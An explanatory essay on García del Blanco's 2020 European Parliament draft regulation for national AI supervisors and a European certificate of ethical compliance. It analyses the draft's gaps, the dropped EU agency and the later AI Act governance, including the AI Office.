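# Ibán García del Blanco's 2020 proposal for national AI supervisors and a European certificate of ethical compliance

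## How Parliament came to ask for an AI law in 2020

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), and attached a full draft of the regulation it wanted. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member, wrote the first version and steered it through Parliament. Under the draft, each member state would have an independent public supervisor to assess high-risk AI. A system that passed would receive a "European certificate of ethical compliance", and makers and users of other AI could apply for the certificate too.

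The EU never adopted that regulation, but in 2024 it adopted an AI law, the AI Act, with different arrangements for supervision. The differences mostly concern how much power should be held at EU level and who should check an AI system before people rely on it.

García del Blanco sat with the Socialists and Democrats, Parliament's centre-left group, and was rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee. A rapporteur is the member a committee appoints to draft its text on one file, negotiate amendments with the other political groups and present the result to the full Parliament (the plenary). Rapporteurs cannot veto later changes to their drafts. García del Blanco's first draft, for example, included an EU agency for AI, which Parliament dropped.

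### Guidelines, a certificate and the White Paper

Several EU bodies had worked on the subject before García del Blanco. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, lists the guidelines' seven requirements. People should stay in control of an AI system, and someone should be accountable for it. The system should be safe and technically sound, protect privacy and personal data, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment.

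The guidelines were voluntary. A company could follow them or ignore them, and no outside body had the job of finding out which.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil-society groups, suggested a certificate for AI products in two opinions, one on the Commission's approach to trustworthy AI and one on the car industry. An independent body would issue the certificate after testing a product for bias, resilience, safety and similar criteria. According to CDE Almería, the committee left open whether the tester should be an agency, a consortium or something else. Testing appealed partly because AI had become too complex to explain fully. Even its developers could not always predict the outcome, and they had to build tools to find out where a system broke down. Companies could use the certificate to show that their AI was safe and in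 line with European values. García del Blanco's certificate resembles this one, although he made assessment compulsory for high-risk AI and gave the work to public authorities.

The Commission started from EU product law, which already covers many everyday goods, such as toys. The law sets general requirements. For example, a toy for small children must not have parts that a child could choke on. European standards organisations set out the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a toy made to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

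Before the toy goes on sale, someone must check it against the requirements. This step is called conformity assessment, and Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes it as a familiar part of EU product legislation. A toy maker that has followed harmonised standards covering all the requirements can do the assessment itself. If the standards have gaps, or the maker has departed from them, it must go to a notified body, an independent assessment organisation, often private, that a member state has authorised. Lifts always need a notified body. The firm responsible then puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it meets the EU rules that apply to it. No public authority approves the toy before it goes on sale, but national market surveillance authorities inspect goods already on the market and can order a firm to correct or withdraw them.

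The European Commission proposed extending this system to AI in its White Paper of 19 February 2020, a consultation document that set out options for a law. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. The strict rules would not normally apply to a hospital's appointment system, because scheduling appointments is not usually risky even though healthcare is a high-risk sector. AI for recruitment and for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a public place, would count as high-risk in any sector.

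High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission thought "an objective, prior conformity assessment would be necessary" to verify some of these. Assessors might test or inspect the system and examine the algorithm and the data used to develop it. If the training data fell short, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU. The Commission also recognised that a prior assessment is poorly suited to verifying some requirements, such as giving users information, and that a system that keeps learning in use may need more than one assessment.

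The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for AI outside the high-risk group. A developer or deployer could earn the label for its product by meeting the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the scheme. The requirements would then bind anyone who used the label.

The February White Paper already contained the outline of Parliament's later request, with a compulsory check for high-risk AI and an optional mark for the rest, but it differed on who would do the checking. The Commission suggested that member states could entrust conformity assessments to notified bodies, as they do for lifts, while national authorities monitored compliance afterwards and cooperated in a European structure. These suggestions were tentative, and the Commission invited comments until 19 May 2020, which left Parliament time to press for a different arrangement.

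### What Article 225 allows

Parliament could not propose the law itself because the Commission has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws, which Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) then amend and adopt. García del Blanco instead used Parliament's limited right of initiative, which allows it only to ask the Commission for a proposal. According to a European Parliament fact sheet, this right comes from the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s.

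That right is now in Article 225 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016). Parliament may request a proposal "by a majority of its component Members", and the Commission must give its reasons if it makes none. Such a majority is more than half of all seats, however many members vote. Parliament had 705 seats in 2020, so a request needed 353 votes.

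The regulation annexed to the 2020 resolution therefore had no legal force, and the Commission was free to write a different text or to refuse. Drafting whole articles made Parliament's request precise enough that the Commission, or anyone else, could later compare the Commission's own proposal with it line by line.

Such requests had gained political weight in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, the newly elected Commission president, promised to answer them with a proposal for a legislative act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) noted her condition that any proposal respect proportionality, subsidiarity (the principle that the EU acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves) and the EU's standards for law-making. This left the Commission wide discretion over what to propose.

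According to *The European Parliament as legislator*, the Commission must reply to a request from Parliament for legislation within three months, and must then either make a proposal within a year or put one in its work programme for the following year. The article describes the Commission's responses as poor in both timing and substance. García del Blanco's request had better prospects than most, because the Commission was already preparing to legislate on AI.

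### From draft report to resolution

His draft was in circulation by May 2020. In *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission*, Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes the draft's first paragraph, under which AI should always respect human oversight and people should be able to take back control at any time. Parliament's committees discussed the draft in May and June alongside several others. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* lists one by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss on liability for damage caused by AI and one by the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné on intellectual property. García del Blanco already had a full text for a regulation, including the certificate and the agency.

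Seven other committees, from foreign affairs to culture, then gave opinions on the proposal. Parltrack, a database that tracks Parliament's procedures, lists 1,489 amendments on the file across all the committees. The adopted text is therefore better read as a compromise among the political groups than as one member's plan.

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report in early October by 20 votes to 0, with 4 abstentions. It voted on Séjourné's report in the same round, with three votes against, according to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*.

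The committee made its case for a law in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), dated 8 October. It called the experts' guidelines "a good starting point" but held that guidance could not ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly. In its view, ethical principles work only where they are part of the law and it is clear who has to assess and monitor compliance. In line with this view, the committee also asked for a supervisory authority in each member state. It also argued that if each country wrote its own AI rules, companies would face differing rules and the EU's single market would suffer.

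The report is also quite cautious, and some of that caution seems intended to win a broad majority. The members wanted a law that closed existing gaps and avoided over-regulation. They asked for proportionate treatment of small companies and for an impact assessment before any further legislative step. They also described the law as a follow-up to the White Paper, so they were trying to shape a plan that the Commission had already begun.

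The plenary adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The votes in favour exceeded the threshold in Article 225 by more than 200. Parliament adopted resolutions on AI liability and on intellectual property the same day.

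### The Commission's reply and the AI Act

The Commission answers requests under Article 225 by letter, as a European Parliament study of its replies explains, and the three-month limit for answering this one ended on 20 January 2021. The Commission gave its substantive answer on 21 April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, within the year allowed. Parliament and the Council then took just over three years to agree on the law and adopt it. Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024 and the Council approved the law on 21 May, according to the copy of the Act on SpringLex (2024). The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July.

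The Act's preamble states that the Act "ensures the protection of ethical principles, as specifically requested by the European Parliament" (quoted from the European Commission's online version, *Recital 8*). A footnote in the official text identifies the request as the resolution of 20 October 2020.

The phrase in the recital is the Commission's own. It appears almost word for word in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, so it dates from before the negotiations on the Act. In the memorandum the Commission also described the resolution and its annexed draft, and recalled von der Leyen's promise about requests under Article 225. The recital is therefore good evidence that the Commission counted the Act as an answer to Parliament, but it may not show more than that.

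It is much weaker evidence that Parliament caused the Act. The European Commission traced its proposal first to von der Leyen's 2019 political guidelines, in which she announced legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI, and then to the White Paper. It also cited calls from the European Council of heads of state and government. On the day of the plenary vote, Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reported that the Commission's work programme already called for AI legislation, although the programme's annexes for 2021 did not list it. Some kind of AI law was probably coming regardless of what Parliament did in October.

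Parliament may still have affected the timing or the content. According to Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*, Rangel, who drafted a later report on that right, named AI among the areas where von der Leyen's Commission had responded promptly to Parliament's requests. On content, the recital mentions only Parliament's request for the protection of ethical principles, not national supervisory authorities or a certificate. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but create no duties, so mentioning García del Blanco's system there would not have brought it into force.

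## García del Blanco's design: a public supervisor that assesses and certifies

Most of García del Blanco's system is in four of the annexed regulation's 24 articles: Article 14 on risk assessment, Article 15 on compliance assessment, Article 16 on the certificate and Article 18 on the supervisory authorities. The committee's version is hard to follow because many of its cross-references are wrong. Article 16 refers to an "Article 7bis" that does not exist, and Article 18 cites Articles 13, 14 and 15 for tasks that are in Articles 14, 15 and 16. The adopted text from the European Parliament (2020) has the same article numbers, with most of the cross-references corrected.

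The regulation would have applied whenever someone developed, deployed or used any part of an AI technology in the EU. All AI would have had to respect EU law, human dignity, autonomy and safety. The stricter duties in Articles 6 to 12 would have covered only high-risk AI, so a supervisory authority would first have had to decide whether a system was high-risk.

### Deciding what is high-risk

Under Article 14, the authority would consider the sector, the specific use and the severity of the possible harm. AI would be high-risk if it carried a significant risk of harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. The draft defined harm broadly, to include financial loss and the loss of privacy, a job or an educational opportunity. Severity would depend partly on how many people the system could affect.

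An annex narrowed the choice by listing eight sectors and 14 uses. The sectors were employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, defence and security, finance, and parts of the public sector such as border control, the courts and social security. The uses included recruitment, grading students, granting loans, medical treatment, automated driving and waste management.

The European Parliament called this list "exhaustive and cumulative", meaning that nothing outside the list counts as high-risk and that the sector and the use must both be on it. A bank's software for granting loans meets both conditions. Its software for sorting post is in a listed sector but has no listed use, so the strict duties would not apply.

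The annex needed more work. It was meant to be exhaustive, but one entry reads "Trading, brokering, taxation, etc." Election campaigns are a listed use, but none of the eight sectors clearly includes political parties, so on a narrow reading a party's software for targeting voters would have escaped the strict duties. Article 14 would have let the Commission fix such gaps by updating the annex through delegated acts, which change details of a law without the full legislative procedure. The Commission would also have kept a common list of high-risk technologies, in cooperation with the national authorities.

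Parliament wanted an "impartial, regulated and external ex-ante assessment", meaning that an outsider, not the maker, would decide a system's category beforehand. The authority was supposed to take the maker's own assessment into account but could reach a different view. Makers had no duty to register or report a new system, and the draft does not explain how else the authority would find out about one.

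### Assessment, monitoring and the certificate

Article 15 would have the authority check whether high-risk AI complies with Articles 6 to 12 and monitor it afterwards. Those articles require that people be able to oversee the system at all times and to alter or stop it. The system must be secure, accurate and easy to explain, and its operators must be able to return it to a safe earlier state. It must be unbiased, and it must not contribute to disinformation or widen the gender gap. The authority would also examine its effect on the environment. Only public authorities could use remote biometric identification in public places, and only for substantial reasons of public interest.

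Makers would have to document their systems and allow audits. Where strictly necessary, they would also give public authorities the source code and data, subject to trade secret and privacy law. The Commission or another EU body would issue binding guidelines on how to test systems, so that authorities in all 27 member states did it in broadly the same way. The guidelines were due by the day the regulation entered into force, 20 days after publication, so the Commission would probably have had to write them while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the law.

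If a high-risk system passed, Article 16 obliged the authority to issue a European certificate of ethical compliance.

Article 18 required each member state to designate an independent public authority for this work. Together with the rest of the draft, it gave the authority a long list of tasks:

- decide which AI is high-risk;
- assess high-risk AI and monitor it afterwards;
- issue certificates, including to makers and users of other AI who apply;
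- act as the first point of contact for suspected breaches, and carry out a compliance assessment in such cases;
- advise organisations on the rules, especially researchers, small firms and start-ups;
- hold regular exchanges with universities, industry and civil society;
- set governance standards for AI and supervise their application.

Parliament asked member states to fund the authorities sufficiently but did not estimate how many staff they would need. The work would have required a demanding range of skills, from software testing to discrimination law and carbon accounting.

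If one body does all these tasks, a citizen or a small firm knows where to go, but the body also has a conflict of interest. The same authority might advise a start-up on how to comply, certify its product and then investigate a complaint about that product, which would mean reviewing its own decision. The draft has no rule that separates the staff who do these jobs.

### Was the certificate voluntary?

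The certificate was voluntary only for AI that was not high-risk. Makers of high-risk AI had to have it assessed, and it received the certificate automatically if it passed. For other AI, any developer, deployer or user could apply, and the authority would then assess the system against the same duties, or only some of them if the nature of the technology justified it. This option resembled the voluntary label in the White Paper, except that a public authority had to assess the system before it could be certified.

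García del Blanco seems to have first proposed a more optional certificate. His original paragraph, reproduced in a May 2020 amendment on Parltrack, had the certificate follow "a request by any developer, deployer or user" and did not treat high-risk AI separately. Paragraph 135 of the adopted resolution mentions such requests only for AI outside the high-risk group.

Parliament also suggested in paragraph 136 that the certificate "could be" a mandatory condition for high-risk AI in public procurement. According to paragraph 77 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), public bodies often contract out their AI work, and their tender conditions should, where appropriate, reflect the ethical standards that bind the bodies themselves.

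The procurement condition appears only in the resolution, not in the articles of the annexed regulation, so it would not have bound public buyers even if the EU had adopted the regulation unchanged. The condition also suggests that members did not think of the certificate as a licence, because a separate rule for public buyers would have added very little if nobody could legally sell high-risk AI without a certificate.

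### A CV-screening tool and a museum chatbot

If a company sold software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers, the authority would almost certainly classify the software as high-risk. Employment is a listed sector, recruitment is a listed use, and a flawed ranking could deny many people the chance of a job.

The company would then have to show how it built and tested the software. The authority would check that a recruiter can override the ranking and that the same CVs produce the same result each time, because the draft required all operations to be reproducible. The software would also have to warn employers about likely errors. If the software passed the checks, the authority would give the company the certificate without requiring an application and would continue to monitor the software.

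The check for discrimination would be harder. Article 9 listed education among the grounds on which AI must not discriminate, yet employers read CVs largely to find out about applicants' education. The draft allowed different treatment if it served a legitimate aim and no less intrusive alternative existed, and its preamble counted "objective requirements for holding a professional occupation" as such an aim. A hospital hiring nurses could therefore rank qualified nurses first, but a warehouse would have more trouble defending a preference for graduates in packing jobs.

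The result could therefore depend on how each employer sets up the software. The draft does not specify whether a certificate for the maker's product would also cover an employer's own settings. An applicant who suspected discrimination could go to the supervisory authority, which would have to assess compliance to support her challenge.

A chatbot that tells museum visitors about opening hours and exhibits could be put into service without any assessment. Museums are not a listed sector, and answering visitors' questions is not a listed use. Even a state museum would fall outside the public-sector entry, which covers only asylum, migration, border controls, the courts and social security. The chatbot would still have to respect the general principles that apply to all AI.

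The maker might want a certificate anyway, perhaps to reassure museums choosing between suppliers. It would apply to the authority through a process designed by the Commission or another EU body. The authority might decide to check only some of the duties, for instance whether the chatbot tells visitors it is a machine and whether its answers are accurate. If the chatbot failed, the maker would not get the certificate but could still sell the chatbot.

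Both products would carry a certificate with the same name, although the authority might have checked the chatbot against only a few of the duties. The draft does not specify what the certificate must state, so a buyer might not know how much the authority had examined. Article 15 also provides for later monitoring only of high-risk AI, so the museum's chatbot could change considerably after certification without anyone checking it again, unless someone complained.

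### The case for the design

The CV tool shows why Parliament wanted more than voluntary guidelines. An applicant cannot inspect the software that ranked her last, and even the employer may not understand it. The European Parliament stressed this "asymmetry" between those who use AI and those who are subject to it. A supervisory authority could examine the software on the applicant's behalf, both before she applied and after a complaint.

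García del Blanco's supporters also wanted to avoid fragmenting the single market. If every member state applied the same duties and method of assessment, the company could design one version of its CV software for the whole EU.

They also expected commercial benefits. If people trusted certified AI, they would be more willing to buy and use it, and European companies would gain what the resolution called "a unique competitive advantage". The report's explanatory statement added that the rules would bind anyone who wanted to operate in the EU, so foreign competitors could not avoid them there. This argument is less certain than the other two because it assumes that buyers would value the certificate enough to make up for the cost and delay of getting it.

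Evas, who worked for Parliament's research service, wrote an economic assessment to accompany García del Blanco's report. *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020) estimated that a common EU approach could add up to €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030.

The figures come from a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the economy as linked sectors and calculates how a change in, say, transport investment affects production and employment elsewhere. The researchers asked a small group of experts how EU action would affect labour supply, labour demand, product demand, investment and productivity. They fed the answers into the model and compared the results with a future in which the EU took no new action.

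The results therefore depend heavily on what those experts expected. Evas acknowledged that the sample was not fully representative and called the results "initial, indicative". The headline result is also close to the most optimistic one. The abstract of *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), which covers the same research, gives a range of €221 billion to €299 billion and 3.3 million to 4.6 million jobs.

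Some of the details are hard to believe. In one scenario, EU action on AI ethics raises employment in construction by 9.3%. The largest percentage gain in value added is in arts, entertainment and recreation, which was not one of the eight sectors the researchers focused on.

The study also has little bearing on the certificate. Evas set out to measure the value of common action at EU level and expressly did not focus on the content of the rules. The estimate therefore cannot show whether assessment by a public authority would bring more growth than another system, or whether the benefits of certification would exceed its costs.

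### What the draft leaves out

The draft set no fines for breaking the rules. It required member states to take "all measures necessary" to implement them, and some would presumably have introduced fines of their own. The amounts could have differed from country to country, the kind of fragmentation Parliament wanted to prevent. The draft did extend EU whistleblower protection to people who reported breaches.

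It is also unclear how long a certificate would last. The CV software's maker might retrain it every few months on new data, so a version that passed in January could behave differently by June. The authority would monitor the software, but no article gives it an express power to withdraw the certificate if it finds a problem. The proposal also has no appeal procedure for a company that fails the assessment. National courts would probably have heard such cases under their ordinary rules on public authorities, so procedures and delays would have differed between countries.

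The word "European" in the certificate's name implies that one certificate would be valid throughout the EU. Parliament probably intended this, since it wanted the rules to apply uniformly, but no article expressly requires national authorities to accept each other's certificates. The draft also does not specify which authority is responsible when a company sells the same system in several countries. An American company with customers in all 27 member states might have been able to choose the authority it expected to be most lenient, or might have faced several assessments.

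The most important omission was that no article expressly prohibited selling or using a high-risk AI system before the authority had certified it, although Article 15 made assessment compulsory. A court might have inferred a ban, because an "ex-ante" classification makes little sense if the maker can ignore the next step. The maker could have replied that its system met all the duties and that the draft required an assessment but set no date for it. The authority had no deadline either, so a strict ban could have kept a lawful product off the market indefinitely.

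The Commission could have filled most of these gaps fairly easily in its own proposal. Adding fines or an expiry date would have left García del Blanco's system intact. Banning uncertified AI would have changed it more, because every delay at a supervisory authority would then have kept AI products off the market for longer.

### Can an authority certify that AI is unbiased?

An assessor can test some of the duties directly by trying the stop function, reading the documentation and checking whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine. Certifying that software is "unbiased", as Article 9 requires, is much harder. The draft defines bias as a "prejudiced personal or social perception" of people, which is an attitude. An assessor cannot measure an attitude in a computer program, so the authority would have to look at the program's results.

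Results can be hard to interpret too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a lorry licence, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women have one. If the software shortlists everyone with a licence, it selects more men than women. To select equal numbers, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. The authority would probably approve the unequal result here, because a driver needs the licence. The decision would be harder if the software preferred people without gaps in their employment, since this could count against women who had taken time off to raise children. The draft doesn't set a threshold for an acceptable difference or provide a method for choosing one.

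Other duties were vaguer still. Article 10 required all high-risk AI to promote "quality education and digital literacy". It is hard to see how traffic-management software could do this, or how an authority could decide that it had failed. The draft also required high-risk AI to be easy to explain, although Parliament admitted in the resolution that explaining a model's result is not always possible.

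The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, considered a similar scheme for AI in the courts. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, adopted an ethical charter in 2018. A CEPEJ working group later examined whether certification against the charter's principles was feasible in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*.

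García del Blanco's draft left the task of making the duties testable to the binding guidelines on assessment. These could have specified, for example, which differences between groups an authority should measure and how large a difference needed a justification. Whoever wrote the guidelines would then have decided much of what "ethical compliance" meant in practice.

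## How much power at EU level: agency, Commission or AI Office

García del Blanco first wanted a new EU agency to set the common criteria for supervising AI. Parliament preferred national authorities, with the Commission or existing EU bodies coordinating them loosely. The AI Act instead has the Commission's AI Office supervise some AI directly and national authorities supervise the rest.

### The agency in the first draft

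In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, Parliament asked the Commission to consider designating a European agency for AI. García del Blanco's draft report called on the Commission to follow up on that request.

Much of his original wording is preserved in amendments by members who wanted to delete it, including those in Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The agency would have supervised the application of the regulation, issued guidance, coordinated the national authorities and developed the certificate. It would also have set objective criteria for assessing risk, which the national authorities would have applied to particular products. For the CV-screening software, the agency would have set the test for "high-risk", and a national authority, such as Spain's, would have decided whether the software met it.

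The draft was less clear about who would issue the certificate. A recital gave the agency the task of "developing and issuing" it, but a paragraph of the resolution mentioned only common criteria and an application process. The regulation would not have created the agency, which first needed a separate, detailed proposal from the Commission.

The main argument for an agency was consistency. If 27 authorities each set their own criteria, the same software could pass in Portugal but fail in Poland. An agency could also employ specialists whom a small country would struggle to hire, and García del Blanco wanted it to promote the EU's approach abroad.

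### The debate of 12 May 2020

The Legal Affairs Committee discussed the draft on 12 May. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020), members broadly supported rules based on risk, but four political groups questioned the agency: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew Europe, the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID) and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR).

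García del Blanco said he was willing to revise his text, as long as the objection was not just about accounting. He told his colleagues that Parliament should give up the agency only "because there is no added value".

García del Blanco had little room to resist because the four groups held about 420 seats, and the other groups could not have reached the majority that Article 225 requires without them. This probably explains the agency's removal better than any argument about its merits.

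### What the amendments deleted

Stéphane Séjourné of Renew proposed deleting the agency's list of tasks, the recital that called it "essential" and the reference to the 2017 resolution. He wanted the Commission to assess whether an EU body was necessary and to explore giving the work to an existing one, such as ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor or the European Ombudsman.

The Data Protection Supervisor and the Ombudsman were unlikely candidates because they mainly oversee the EU's own institutions, not companies that sell software. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was a closer fit because it already helped prepare European certification schemes for digital products.

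Andrzej Halicki, a Polish EPP member, tabled an amendment whose stated goal was "to avoid creation of another one agency" (Parltrack, *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)*). He still wanted full harmonisation, but through strict rules on cooperation between member states. National authorities would issue the certificates and, together with the Commission and other EU bodies, draw up a single list of high-risk AI.

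This approach has practical advantages. A banking supervisor already knows how lenders assess borrowers, and people can complain to a national authority in their own language. Member states can also give new tasks to existing bodies without waiting for the EU to set up an agency. But rules on cooperation do not by themselves settle cases in which two authorities disagree.

García del Blanco at first kept the EU body in his proposal. His own amendments, dated 29 May like those of his critics, appear in Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2012(INL)*. In the paragraph on the benefits of an EU body, he changed only the description of the certification, adding the word "European".

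### The compromise in Article 20

The compromise replaced the agency with wording that recurs throughout the adopted text. This wording left coordination to the Commission, to any other "relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" the EU might choose, or to both. It allowed a new agency but did not require one.

The European Parliament's report reflects both critics' ideas. A recital tasks the Commission with finding "an appropriate solution" for coordination, which is close to Halicki's wording. Paragraph 128 names ENISA, the Data Protection Supervisor and the Ombudsman as examples of existing bodies, as Séjourné had. In paragraph 129 the members kept García del Blanco's claim about benefits to industry and public awareness, but attributed those benefits to "such coordination" instead of "such a body". They therefore never found that the agency lacked added value, the test he had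 set in May.

Several of the coordinator's tasks in Article 20 of the annexed regulation were forms of support, namely sharing information, giving opinions to national authorities, identifying best practice and hosting a working group on security and defence. Paragraph 131 added help with suspected breaches, such as consulting consumer bodies in other countries. Paragraph 130 suggested a centre of expertise for academics, industry and consumer organisations.

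In the final draft, the coordinator's strongest power was to prepare the binding guidelines on how national authorities assess compliance, which were the most powerful instrument at EU level. They seem to have come from Séjourné, a critic of the agency, who had proposed in almost the same words that the Commission write such guidelines.

The coordinator had much less influence over individual cases. It was supposed to ensure that national authorities assessed risk consistently, but it would only be "taking note of" their compliance assessments. If the Spanish authority had certified the CV software and the French authority had then found that it discriminated against women, the coordinator could have issued an opinion, but Article 20 gave it no power to decide which authority was right. By contrast, under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a board of national authorities can settle certain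 cross-border disputes with a binding decision.

In the explanatory statement attached to the October report, García del Blanco still wrote that "establishing a European agency" to supervise the regulation would harmonise the national frameworks. Members do not vote on explanatory statements, so this was his own view, not part of Parliament's request. The sentence may be left over from the first draft, since the statement later refers more vaguely to a "supervisory body or bodies".

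### From a board to an office inside the Commission

The European Commission did not propose an agency in April 2021 either. Its draft AI Act provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board made up of national supervisors and chaired by the Commission.

Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) thought the EU needed more than that. In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, they drew up terms of reference for an agency and compared it with the proposed board. They based the design on legal and conceptual analysis, a focus group and consultation with experts. They noted that AI products cross borders easily while laws usually apply only within them, and that the EU can legislate for all its member states. They also thought the definition of AI would need regular updating as the technology changes, and that a permanent agency could help with this.

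Stahl and colleagues make a reasonable case that an agency could be useful, but they set out to study how the EU should design one. Their work is therefore weaker evidence on whether an agency would do better than a well-staffed Commission department, which the EU eventually chose.

Parliament again proposed something like García del Blanco's agency in June 2023. Its negotiating position on the AI Act called for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, and for a single national supervisory authority in each member state. The text agreed with the Council included neither idea in that form.

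The final Act has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission. According to Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, it sits within DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, and uses that department's staff. The Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, before Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act. An independent agency would have needed founding legislation and its own director and budget, and would probably have taken years to start work.

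There is also a legal argument for using the Commission. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU can delegate to bodies that the treaties do not mention, although it relaxed the limits somewhat in 2014. An agency with wide discretion to judge and punish AI companies might have faced a legal challenge. The Commission already makes such decisions in competition cases.

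The AI Board only advises and coordinates. Each member state sends one representative for a renewable three-year term, and the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor attend as observers. Pinto describes two further bodies that together resemble the centre of expertise in paragraph 130. One is an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society. The other is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

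### National authorities under the AI Act

García del Blanco's draft required one independent public authority in each country. The AI Act requires at least two kinds of authority. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market, and notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that assess such systems. A country can divide market surveillance among several bodies if it names one of them as the single point of contact.

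Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, and most were late. Pinto surveyed all 27 countries and found that, a week before the deadline, 21 had not submitted a national law to implement the Act. Thirteen had not announced which authorities they would choose. Plans were available for the other 14, but only 12 were official plans of the government in office. A small party had proposed the Bulgarian plan, and the German plan predated a change of government.

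Most countries with plans relied on existing regulators. They tended to centralise the approval of assessment organisations but spread market surveillance across several bodies. Only some included their data protection authority. Pinto used public documents and some machine translation, so she may have missed plans that governments were still discussing privately.

In May 2026, when Parliament and the Council agreed to amend the Act, they cited the "delayed establishment" of national governance as one reason compliance was harder than expected (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

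García del Blanco's system might well have met the same problem. His draft gave member states one year from the regulation's entry into force to notify the Commission of their laws on supervisory authorities, about as long as the AI Act allowed. A delay would also have done more damage than under the AI Act, because only a supervisory authority could assess high-risk AI and issue the certificate. Companies in a country without one could not have had their systems certified, even if they wanted to.

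Spain came closest to his model. In August 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Spanish government approved the statute of AESIA, a dedicated AI supervisory agency based in A Coruña. But the government's draft law of March 2025 divided supervision between AESIA and other bodies, including the data protection authority and financial regulators. A specialist agency can concentrate technical knowledge, but supervision still needs regulators who know banking or the courts.

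### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is mainly responsible for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. García del Blanco's draft did not deal with such models separately. It identified high-risk AI by sector and use, which works poorly for a model with no single use.

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Central supervision makes sense because a few large companies supply the same models throughout the EU, so 27 national supervisors would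 repeat much of each other's testing.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, gave the AI Office more to supervise. The EU published it on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation 20250359 introducing AI Offices exclusive competence* records that the office's new powers took effect on 2 August.

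The AI Office alone now supervises many AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in its group, developed. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a model developer offers its own chatbot to the public, the AI Office will usually supervise both. If a small Spanish firm builds a museum chatbot on that developer's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority supervises the chatbot.

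Substantial exceptions stay with national authorities, in areas where knowledge of the sector matters most. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists AI in products such as those under EU safety legislation, certain other high-risk systems, and AI for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts.

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. According to the Council of the European Union, these include requesting information, inspecting premises, accepting binding commitments from companies and imposing fines. García del Blanco's agency would mainly have coordinated national authorities, and the draft gave it no comparable list of powers. The EU therefore now has a body with more direct power over companies than the agency that four political groups questioned in 2020.

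### Independence and complaints

The AI Office is less independent than García del Blanco wanted supervisors to be. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the AI Office answers to the Commission, which both promotes and regulates the European AI industry. An official might hesitate to act against a company that the Commission hopes will invest in Europe. A separate agency would have reduced this risk, though it would still have depended on the EU budget and on a board that probably included member states.

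Funding also affects the AI Office's independence. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council urged the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The request is in a recital and is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of staff.

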